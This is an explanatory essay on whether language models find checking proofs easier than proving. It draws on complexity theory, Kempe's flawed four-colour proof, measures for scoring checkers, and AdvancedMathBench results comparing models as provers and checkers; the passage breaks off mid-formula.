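# Whether checking proofs is easier than proving for language models

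## The claim that checking is easier, and its source in complexity theory

Checking a mathematical proof seems to take less work than finding one. Mathematicians may search for a proof for decades, then read it in an afternoon once someone finds it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, makes this impression precise for proofs in a formal language. Most researchers in the field believe the precise claim, though nobody has proved it. Language models now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and the same or other models judge whether those proofs are right. Whether checking is still easier in that setting is an empirical question that complexity theory does not settle.

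The question matters in practice because models write proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once, offering full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution of mathematics. Their complaint rests on a view they have held since 1979, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that their attention is limited. The point about attention doesn't depend on calling the release pollution. The computer scientist William Gasarch wrote in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts.

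Language models that could check proofs would ease the shortage. Tim Gehrunger, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), reports that many colleagues already run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Catching mistakes in some drafts is a smaller achievement than *certifying* a proof, which means establishing that every step is valid, not just failing to find a mistake. Much of the disagreement about whether checking is easy comes from confusing these two tasks.

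A model or person that writes a proof is the *prover*, and one that judges whether a proof is valid is the *checker*. Many papers call the prover a generator or solver and the checker a verifier.

### Formal proofs and certificates

In a *formal proof*, every step follows a fixed rule that a program can test mechanically. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₘ. Each entry Aᵢ either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". To check the proof, a program tests whether each entry is an axiom and, if not, searches the earlier entries for such a pair. Even a simple program needs at most about m² comparisons per entry and m³ for the whole list, so making the list ten times as long raises this limit about a thousandfold.

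Hardly any mathematician writes like this. An *informal proof* is written in ordinary mathematical prose and leaves steps for the reader to fill in. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who remarked in 1893 that a proof can easily be made to look short by skipping links in the chain of inference. The reader then has to decide whether each gap can be filled, which makes an informal proof harder to check than its length suggests.

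Complexity theory extends the idea of a checkable proof to other kinds of problems. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in *polynomial time*, that is, in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. Exponential growth is much faster. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official problem statement for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize, defines the class NP using a checking relation R that a program can test in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if it has such a relation and, for every input w, the answer is yes exactly when R(w, y) holds for some string y no longer than a fixed power of the length of w. The string y is called a *certificate*.

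The number 7 is a certificate that 91 is composite, and one division confirms it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a harder case in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), which is whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 such users is a certificate, and a program can confirm it by looking up all 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

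Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P ≠ NP, there are problems whose answers can be checked quickly but for which no general method finds answers quickly.

The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate for a "yes" answer but not for a "no". For the hardest problems in NP, Cook notes, theorists think that short evidence for a "no" doesn't exist in general. A list of three hundred names can show that a group of friends of that size exists, but showing that none exists may require ruling out every possible group. Similarly, a checker can show that a proof is flawed by pointing to a single flaw, but showing that it has none means vouching for every step. This difference hardly matters for a formal proof, because every step is written out and can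 be checked mechanically.

### Bounded proof search and Gödel's letter

No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. But an algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by listing every string up to that length and checking each one. Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017) begins with this procedure and points out that it takes exponential time. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, the length of a line or two of text.

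Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The problem is in NP because a given proof can be checked in polynomial time. It is complete because a program can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for bounded proof search would give a fast method for all of them. Complexity theory supports the claim that checking is easier in exactly this sense, that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm decides bounded provability in polynomial time, while checking a formal proof still takes only polynomial time. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) argues that discovering proofs typically involves an unbounded search, while verifying them does not.

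The logician Kurt Gödel described the problem in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann on 20 March 1956, fifteen years before anyone named it. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) considers a machine that determines whether a formula F has a proof of n symbols. He defines φ(n) as the largest number of steps the machine needs for any formula F, and asks how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine. If φ(n) grew only like kn or kn², for some constant k, machines could entirely take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician could pick n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question.

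Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows slowly, which would make finding proofs feasible. One reason was that the only lower bound he could see was linear, φ(n) ≥ kn. He also knew of finite problems in which a clever method cuts N steps of trial and error to about log N, which is the size of saving required. Buss later proved the linear bound, but it leaves open nearly the whole range between linear growth and exponential search. Buss himself thinks no feasible method can exist. He argues from the experience of mathematics that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, and that some of this difficulty takes the form of bounded proof search with moderate n. The premise is plausible, but the record of mathematical discovery it rests on changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

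The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* describes the question in the letter as arguably the first formulation of P versus NP.

### What P ≠ NP would not establish

The P versus NP problem was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in the Computational Complexity post that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. Basu and Sabin (2026) quote him in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* as feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Two days before he wrote that, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and it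 does not imply P ≠ NP.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would tell us little about language models, because the running time in Cook's definitions is a worst case, the maximum over all inputs of a given length. Cook points out that if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might still have a fast algorithm that works on "most" inputs. The theorems that interest mathematicians are an unusual selection of formulas, and they need not be the hard ones. In 2024 Dean and Naibo gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an open question. Basu and Sabin report that on 20 November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof of it made with the help of the company's model Claude. This doesn't affect the NP-completeness of bounded proof search, since one solved instance has no bearing on how fast the running time grows.

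A short proof that took decades to find does little to support P ≠ NP, which is a claim about every possible algorithm. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an eight-page AI proof that settled a question number theorists had failed to answer for decades, and that mathematicians then cut to five pages. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman commented that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP. The case fits the intuition that proofs are easier to check than to find very well, but the decades of failure show only how hard the search was for people.

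The claim is also asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer. An algorithm that takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps counts as exponential and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, yet Aaronson concedes that the exponential one is preferable at any practical length. He replies that such algorithms are rare and that, in practice, polynomial time has gone together with usable speed. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not show how much easier checking is than proving for a particular model and theorem. A single theorem has no growth rate. Aaronson (2008) observes in *Scott Aaronson's Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 76, Dated Jan. 11, 2008* that a provable theorem has a proof of some constant size, and that growth becomes a question only when one asks about proofs of at most n symbols and lets n vary.

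A more basic mismatch is that complexity theory assumes a checker that is never wrong, whereas the error rate of a language model judging prose proofs is uncertain. Cook notes that if P = NP, with a practical algorithm, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. To find *intelligible* proofs, he adds, one would first need an algorithm that recognises them. He calls the question of how far people can build efficient recognisers of good work a fundamental problem in artificial intelligence. A language model that judges prose proofs is an attempt to build such a recogniser.

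### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think checking is easier than finding because they draw on a biased sample. People who think about P versus NP consider problems in NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, so their examples are already selected for easy checking. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether a given program halts.

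A comment under the post gives a less extreme example. Anyone with a computer can choose two large primes and multiply them, but someone who receives only the product and wants to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors faces the problem of factoring it.

The most precise reply accepts the example but disputes its relevance. The commenter writes that P and NP are classes of decision problems, and a decision problem does not come with one fixed way of proving a "yes". Wentworth has fixed the proof system, because his checker receives only a program. If we can choose any proof system that is sound and complete (it proves only true answers, and all of them), checking is never harder than finding. Let A be an algorithm that finds a proof for input x whenever there is one and otherwise reports failure. In a new system, let every "proof" be the empty string, and let the checker run A on x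 and accept if A succeeds. Checking in the new system then takes as much computation as finding a proof did in the old one. This is the trivial argument that P is contained in NP. The claim that P ≠ NP is that some problems have a proof system in which checking is tractable, but none in which finding proofs is tractable. The remedy is to require a proof of halting along with the program in the halting example, and to require the primes in the example of a product of two primes.

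The reply is right about what P ≠ NP asserts, but it helps less with a model that reads prose. There the proof system really is fixed, because the checker gets whatever argument the prover wrote, including any gaps. The checker can still ignore the proof and solve the problem itself, but then it is only as good as a prover. Requiring formal proofs, which proof assistants such as Lean can check mechanically, restores the freedom to choose the proof system.

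A commenter in the same discussion objects that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that a checker who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. The reply is that reviewers manage because nobody requires them to catch every problem, and that an adversary will look for cases that seem obvious and are wrong. The first commenter responds that once someone has pointed to a specific flaw, confirming it is usually easy. Another participant questions how much this helps, since repeatedly finding and fixing flaws ends with a report that nothing is wrong, and that report is hard to verify.

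Confirming a flaw and certifying a proof are different tasks, so neither side refutes the other. A checker that sends back whatever is not obvious avoids accepting some bad proofs, but it also rejects good ones.

### Three readings for language models

Applied to language models, "checking is easier than proving" can mean that checking takes less computation. The mathematician John D. Cook (a different Cook) applies the idea to generative AI in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). His example is the product of two 1000-digit primes. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but confirming them by multiplication takes a split second. Where checking is that much easier, an unreliable generator can still be useful. Multiplication, however, is always right as well as fast. A language model can read ten pages in seconds and return the wrong verdict, and making it more reliable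 may take more computation. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a test of how well models write and judge proofs, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) run their own automatic checker eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if it passes every time.

The claim can also mean that a model *judges proofs more accurately than it proves theorems*. This is hard to test by comparing success rates, because guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but proves almost no theorems. A model that proves 40% of a set of theorems and correctly judges 60% of a set of proofs is therefore not necessarily better at judging.

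On a third reading, a checker *improves a prover's output* by picking one of its several attempts. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* gives a mathematical version, in which an error-free verifier decides whether a partly written text still has an acceptable continuation. Even in very simple settings, access to such a verifier can make an intractable generation problem tractable. Real checkers can make mistakes, so researchers have to measure the improvement, which they call the generation–verification gap.

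### Scoring a checker

A checker that only accepts or rejects proofs can make two kinds of error, so researchers report two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of valid proofs it accepts. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs it rejects. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) treats the TNR as the primary measure of how well a model identifies incorrect proofs.

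Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead. If 90 of 100 proofs are valid, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate and has checked nothing. Kong and colleagues therefore report *balanced F1*, the harmonic mean of the two rates:

balanced F1 = (2 × TPR × TNR) / (TPR + TNR)

This score uses the TNR where the more familiar F1 score uses precision, the share of accepted proofs that are valid. *Hard2Verify* (2025), another benchmark for checkers, calls this score "balanced F1" to avoid confusing the two.

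Suppose a checker is given 100 proofs, 40 valid and 60 invalid. It accepts 36 of the valid ones, for a TPR of 90%, and rejects 24 of the invalid ones, for a TNR of 40%. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 90 × 40 / 130, or 55.4. The table compares this checker with some simpler ones.

| Checker | TPR | TNR | Ordinary mean | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% at random | 90 | 10 | 50 | 18 |
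| Flips a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The checker in the example | 90 | 40 | 65 | 55.4 |
| Equally good at both tasks | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

A checker that flips a fair coin accepts half of the valid proofs and rejects half of the invalid ones, so it scores 50%. A checker that accepts everything has a TNR of zero, so its score is also zero. More generally, a checker that accepts a fraction p of proofs at random has a TPR of p and a TNR of 1 − p, so its balanced F1 is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The checker in the example accepts nine valid proofs in ten, but it is only a little better than a coin flip by this measure.

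Balanced F1 does not measure how likely an accepted proof is to be valid, which also depends on the prover. Suppose a prover makes 100 attempts at hard theorems and 20 are valid. The example checker accepts 18 of those and 48 of the 80 invalid ones, so 27% of the accepted proofs are valid, compared with 20% of all attempts. This is an improvement, as the third reading requires, but most accepted proofs are still wrong. With a TNR of 95%, the checker would accept only 4 invalid proofs, and 82% of the accepted proofs would be valid. These figures assume that the checker detects this prover's mistakes as well as it detects any others. If it misses mistakes for the same reasons that the prover makes them, the true share of valid proofs will be lower.

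## Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem: why prose proofs are harder to check

Human checkers also accept invalid proofs, and the best-known example stood for eleven years. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Bray Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879. In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which one of Kempe's steps fails.

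### Kempe's argument and the double swap

In *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, Sipka reconstructs the argument as a proof by induction. Suppose four colours are enough for every map of n countries, and take a map of n + 1. Kempe showed, correctly, that it contains a country X with at most five neighbours. Remove X, let its neighbours fill the space, and colour the remaining n countries with four colours. Then put X back. If its neighbours use at most three colours, X gets an unused one. Otherwise, some countries must be recoloured to free a colour for X.

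Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours in part of the map. The red and green countries, for example, form one or more connected regions, and every country bordering one of these regions is blue or yellow. Swapping red and green throughout one region therefore never gives neighbouring countries the same colour.

Suppose X's four neighbours, in order around it, are A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). If A and C lie in different red-green regions, swapping the colours in A's region turns A green and leaves C green, so red is free for X. If A and C lie in the same region, that region and X together form a ring that separates B from D. No blue-yellow region can cross the ring, so swapping blue and yellow in the region containing B leaves D yellow and frees blue for X.

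With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Let the neighbours be A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue). If A and C lie in different red-yellow regions, or A and D in different red-green regions, a single swap frees red as before. Otherwise, a red-yellow region joins A to C and a red-green region joins A to D. To free blue, Kempe had to recolour both B and E, so he swapped blue and green in the region containing B and, at the same time, blue and yellow in the region containing E.

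| Neighbour of X | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swaps | red | blue | yellow | green | blue |
| After both swaps | red | green | yellow | green | yellow |

Each swap is valid on its own. The red-yellow ring through A and C keeps the first swap from reaching D, and the red-green ring through A and D keeps the second from reaching C. Kempe wrongly assumed that both swaps remain valid when made together. The two rings can cross at a red country, and the blue-green region containing B may then include a green country from the ring through A and D. The first swap turns that country blue, which breaks the ring the second swap relies on.

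This happens on Heawood's map. A green country in the region containing B borders a yellow country in the region containing E, and the two swaps turn both countries blue. Making the swaps one after the other doesn't help because, as Heawood put it, either one "prevents the other from being of any avail".

The flaw is simply that the two regions can touch. Sipka suggests two reasons why it went unnoticed. The paper is almost entirely prose, and its sixteen diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions, so none shows the argument applied to a complicated map. The proof did attract interest. Kempe published two improved versions, and the second led P. G. Tait, a professor at Edinburgh, to write two papers on the problem. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, these contain clever ideas and a number of basic errors. Nobody knows how many readers worked through the double swap,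 so the eleven years the flaw went unnoticed don't measure how hard it was to find, though they do show that publication and acclaim were poor evidence that anyone had checked that step.

### A flawed proof of a true theorem

Heawood's map is a counterexample to Kempe's step but not to the theorem. The map can be coloured with four colours, although Kempe's procedure fails to find the colouring. Neither Kempe nor any contemporary could repair the step, but Heawood proved that five colours are enough for every map, since with a fifth colour a single swap is enough.

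Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. They followed Kempe's plan, which Theorem of the Day describes in two steps. The first is to find a set of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them. The second is to show that any map containing one can be reduced to a smaller map whose colouring extends to the original. Kempe's configurations were countries with at most five neighbours, and his proof failed for countries with five. Appel and Haken used a different and much larger set. In 1989 they wrote that Kempe's argument contained "most of the basic ideas" of the correct proof.

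Errors in published proofs are common, though nobody has a good estimate of how common. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 catalogue of 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, gives evidence that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem, but the figure is rough because the evidence comes from one careful reviewer, George Bergman. Lamport had earlier told audiences that a third contained incorrect *theorems*, and published the note to correct this. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that relies mostly on anecdotes, claims that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims. If that is right, far fewer than a third of papers contain incorrect theorems.

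A checker that assesses whether the theorem is true, instead of whether the argument proves it, would have accepted Kempe's proof. Human readers are prone to this too. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) observes that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with minimal checking and are very sceptical of surprising ones even when every line is correct.

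### Filling a gap is itself proving

Kempe's sentence about the double swap assumes, without saying so, that the two swaps don't interfere with each other. To check the sentence, a reader has to prove that assumption or find a map that contradicts it, and Kempe's paper provides neither. Every gap in an informal proof, large or small, leaves the reader with the same kind of task, which is to find valid steps from the statement before the gap to the statement after it. A checker of formal proofs never has to search for a proof in this way.

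Suppose a checker fills the gaps in a proof by brute force. The proof has 20 stated steps, each step leaves out five lines of formal proof, and each line has 10 possible choices. Filling one gap takes at most 10⁵ tries, so filling all 20 takes at most 2 million. A prover without the stated steps has to find all 100 lines, which takes up to 10¹⁰⁰ tries. The stated steps divide one long search into 20 short ones, so the tries for each search add up instead of multiplying.

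Now suppose one of the 20 gaps hides 50 lines. That gap alone takes up to 10⁵⁰ tries, and the cost of the other 19 is negligible beside it. With b choices per line and k gaps of g₁, …, gₖ lines, the two costs are:

filling the gaps = b^g₁ + … + b^gₖ

finding the whole proof = b^(g₁ + … + gₖ)

The largest gap accounts for nearly all of the first sum, so the advantage of checking depends on it.

| Gaps in the proof | Tries to fill the gaps | Tries to find the whole proof |
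|---|---|---|
| 20 gaps of 5 lines | 2 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 19 gaps of 5 lines and one of 10 | about 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁵ |
| 19 gaps of 5 lines and one of 50 | about 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁴⁵ |
| One gap of 100 lines | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

With a 50-line gap, proving still takes 10⁹⁵ times as much work as checking. But checking would take about 10³³ years at a billion tries a second, so it is impractical too.

Neither people nor language models search blindly. A reader who knows the subject may see only two plausible choices for each line, so filling the 50-line gap would take about 10¹⁵ tries, or 13 days at the same speed. An expert can therefore fill some gaps that a student cannot. Proving also requires the knowledge that narrows these choices, which suggests that a model's ability to check prose proofs will depend partly on its ability to prove.

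Failing to fill a gap is also weak evidence that the step is wrong. After 10⁵ failed tries, the checker in the example has ruled out every five-line filling, but a six-line one may exist. Heawood had a map on which the step gives the wrong result, so he didn't need to rely on a failed search.

Mathematicians leave many gaps on purpose. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguishes three kinds of gap that look alike to a reader. In an *enthymematic* gap, the author has the missing reasoning in mind but doesn't write it down. In an *untraversed* gap, the author has never checked in detail that each statement follows from the ones before. An *inferential* gap is a mistake, because the argument the author has in mind is not a proof. Kempe's double swap was an inferential gap, but on the page it looked as plausible as the steps around it.

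Line Edslev Andersen's *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), based on interviews with mathematicians about how they referee, reports that refereeing limits certain kinds of intentional gap in published proofs. A manuscript that a model writes and a company posts directly has not been refereed.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof with gaps rigorous. On the "standard view", a rigorous proof is one that could be written out as a formal proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes this view as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, points out that it is hard to see how mathematicians could reliably meet this standard, because formal proofs are complex and fragile and informal proofs look quite different from them. He answers that mathematicians have ways of writing and organising proofs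 that make reliability possible. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, replies that Avigad's observations do not threaten critics of the standard view and may even help them.

Both sides of that dispute accept that mathematicians' habits do much to keep informal proofs reliable. A language model can imitate the style of a careful proof without taking the same care. Klowden and Tao write that experienced readers get a first impression of an argument, its "smell", well before they check individual steps. Human authors with poor intuition usually make enough superficial mistakes to arouse suspicion. AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain a fundamental error, which leaves the reader with fewer clues about where to look.

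### Finding one flaw and certifying every step

A checker can reject a proof after finding one bad step, but has to check every step before accepting it. Logicians have studied a similar asymmetry in statements of the form "A and B", where a proof has to establish both parts but a refutation of either part is enough. Baez (2025), in *Terry Tao on duality in logic*, points to Mike Shulman's work on a logic that explains each statement by both what counts as a proof of it and what counts as a refutation. Shulman's reason is that constructive mathematicians often need to know both.

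Certifying long proofs also requires a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a checker examines each step separately, wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps, and rejects a proof if it objects to any step. If its errors are independent, it accepts a valid 20-step proof with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and a valid 300-step proof with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To accept 95% of valid 300-step proofs, it could wrongly object to at most about one valid step in 5,800.

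Testing this checker only on invalid proofs would hide how often it rejects valid ones. Suppose it notices a bad step 80% of the time, and give it 300-step proofs that each contain one bad step. It rejects 99% of them (its TNR), though many of its objections are to steps that are fine. It accepts only 5% of valid proofs (its TPR), so its balanced F1 is about 9.

In practice, a checker's errors are unlikely to be independent. A checker that misunderstands a definition may object every time the definition appears, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer proofs. The rate of wrong rejections would then be lower than 95%, but it would still tend to rise with the length of the proof.

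If each objection gets a second check that is independent and equally accurate, the rate of false alarms falls from 1% to 0.01% per step, and the checker wrongly rejects only about 3% of valid 300-step proofs. But the second check also dismisses some correct objections, so the checker catches a bad step 64% of the time instead of 80%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step is much less of a problem when a person reads the objections. A valid 300-step proof produces three false alarms on average, and the reader can check those three places and move on. The same checker can therefore be useful for finding errors even if it is useless for deciding which proofs to accept.

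### Tao's case for using unreliable tools as critics

The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar but more general argument in a series of three posts in July 2025. He starts from cybersecurity's distinction between a "blue team", which builds a secure system, and a "red team", which looks for its weaknesses. In mathematics, Tao (2025) writes, the blue team might propose speculative ideas for solving a problem, while the red team checks the arguments for formal errors and raises heuristic objections. He has found that the strongest collaborations have roughly equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, as he calls the two groups.

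In the first post, quoted in qsort's *The Dual Roles of Blue and Red Teams in Cybersecurity*, Tao explains why unreliable contributors may be more useful on the red team. A blue team's output is only as strong as its weakest part. Red-team contributions can often be added together, so a report of a serious vulnerability and a trivial one is more useful than a report of the serious one alone. In the last post, quoted in the online discussion *Tao on “blue team” vs. “red team” LLMs*, Tao concludes that it may be better to have AI tools criticise the work of human experts than replace it.

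A reader in that discussion objects to the weakest-link premise because a corridor with several doors one behind another is as strong as its strongest door, and good security systems have such layers. The premise fits proofs better, because if one step fails, the proof doesn't establish anything that depends on it, even if every other step is sound. But Kempe's broken proof supplied the plan for the correct one, so unreliable provers can be valuable if somebody catches their errors. Tao allows for this if the red team can catch almost all of the errors.

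The premise that criticisms add up is less secure, because false alarms take time to dismiss. Programmers in the same discussion disagree about a similar problem with software tests written by language models. One trusts such tests almost completely, since a wrong test is easy to remove. Another, who has worked on old code, says wrong tests do more harm than wrong code, because later programmers can't tell whether the test or the program is at fault. A mistaken objection to a proof may take a minute to dismiss, or it may require the reader to fill a 50-line gap. If each 300-step proof drew three false alarms, a release of 722 such manuscripts would produce more than 2,000.

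Tao adds that unreliable red-team contributions are valuable only if they add to the work of more reliable members rather than replace it. The argument therefore supports using a language model as a critic alongside a competent referee, but not treating a proof as certified when a model has found no errors and no referee has read it.

By March 2026 Tao was putting more emphasis on how strong the checking was. Klowden and Tao still consider AI relatively safe for reviewing human work, but unsafe for any construction that the red team, whether people or proof assistants, cannot verify. VUB, a university in Brussels, reports that Tao similarly advises individual users to let AI build something only if they can fully evaluate the result themselves. This version of the argument fits the autumn of 2026 better, since models were already writing hundreds of proofs by then.

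## AdvancedMathBench: the same models proving and judging

AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, is the most direct comparison of language models as provers and as checkers. They asked eleven models to write proofs and, separately, to judge model-written proofs. GPT-5.5 counts as two of the eleven because it ran at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and "xhigh". Since the same models did both tasks, the results show whether better provers are also better checkers.

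### The problems, the proofs and the expert verdicts

The proving half, ProverBench, has 245 problems, 200 from undergraduate exams and textbooks and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams, graduate textbooks and a contest for university students. One undergraduate problem is to prove that, for two positive semidefinite matrices A and B of the same size, AB = 0 exactly when the trace of AB (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 0. The proof is short once someone thinks of taking square roots. The trace of AB equals the sum of the squared entries of √A√B, so if the trace is zero, √A√B is the zero matrix, and so is AB.

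The judging half, VerifierBench, has 888 proofs, all written by models. To find proofs that were hard to judge, Kong and colleagues had a fairly small model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the verdicts:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of checks that accept the proof. The entropy is 0 for a unanimous verdict, 0.54 for a 7–1 split and 1 for an even split. AdvancedMathBench kept plausible proofs on which the small model's verdicts were split and dropped those that were trivial for it to judge.

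Experts with PhD-level training then read each proof in full and marked two kinds of error. A *fatal error* breaks the whole argument. A *recoverable error* is a local fault, such as a slip in notation, that a small correction would fix. The experts marked both because model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip before the fatal error, so recording only the first error would miss the fatal one.

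Like Kempe's proof, one of the 888 proofs is a flawed argument for a true theorem, in this case that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves enclosing a given area. The model shows that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and so must be a circle, and in its last step concludes that the circle is shortest. But it never proves that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal error. The same kind of reasoning would show that 1 is the largest whole number, since no whole number above 1 can be the largest when its square is larger. An earlier step mixes up two conventions for the direction of a vector, which the experts marked as recoverable.

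Each checker lists the errors it finds. An empty list counts as accepting the proof, and a list with any substantive error counts as rejecting it. The benchmark's first score uses only these verdicts. The second also considers whether the checker's reasons are right, and is assigned by another model, gpt-oss-120b, which compares the checker's list with the experts' notes. A rejection gets full credit if it identifies all the relevant errors and adds no serious false ones, 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses lesser ones, and 0.5 if its reasons are mostly wrong. A wrong verdict gets no credit. Human assessors agreed with gpt-oss-120b's scoring 96.7% of the time, which is plausible because comparing two lists of errors is much easier than finding the errors.

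### Lenient and strict checkers

GPT-5.5-xhigh scored highest at proving, with 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the qualifying-exam problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest at judging when reasons were graded too, with a balanced F1 of 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 64.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs and earned an average credit of 0.79 per rejection, which gives a true negative rate of 55.8. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 led at both levels of effort.

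| Model | Proving, undergraduate | Proving, qualifying exam | TPR, verdicts | TNR, verdicts | Balanced F1, verdicts | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 53.3 | 46.1 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
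| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

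Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover of undergraduate theorems but the worst checker when scored only on its verdicts. It accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs, but also 62.1% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the invalid ones. Claude's balanced F1 of 54.4 is barely better than a coin flip and slightly below that of gpt-oss-120b, which proved only 2.2% of the qualifying-exam problems.

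Balanced F1 depends on how well a checker tells valid proofs from invalid ones, and also on how much doubt it needs before it rejects one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. Suppose each proof gives the checker an impression of soundness, and that the impressions of valid and invalid proofs follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is then

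d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

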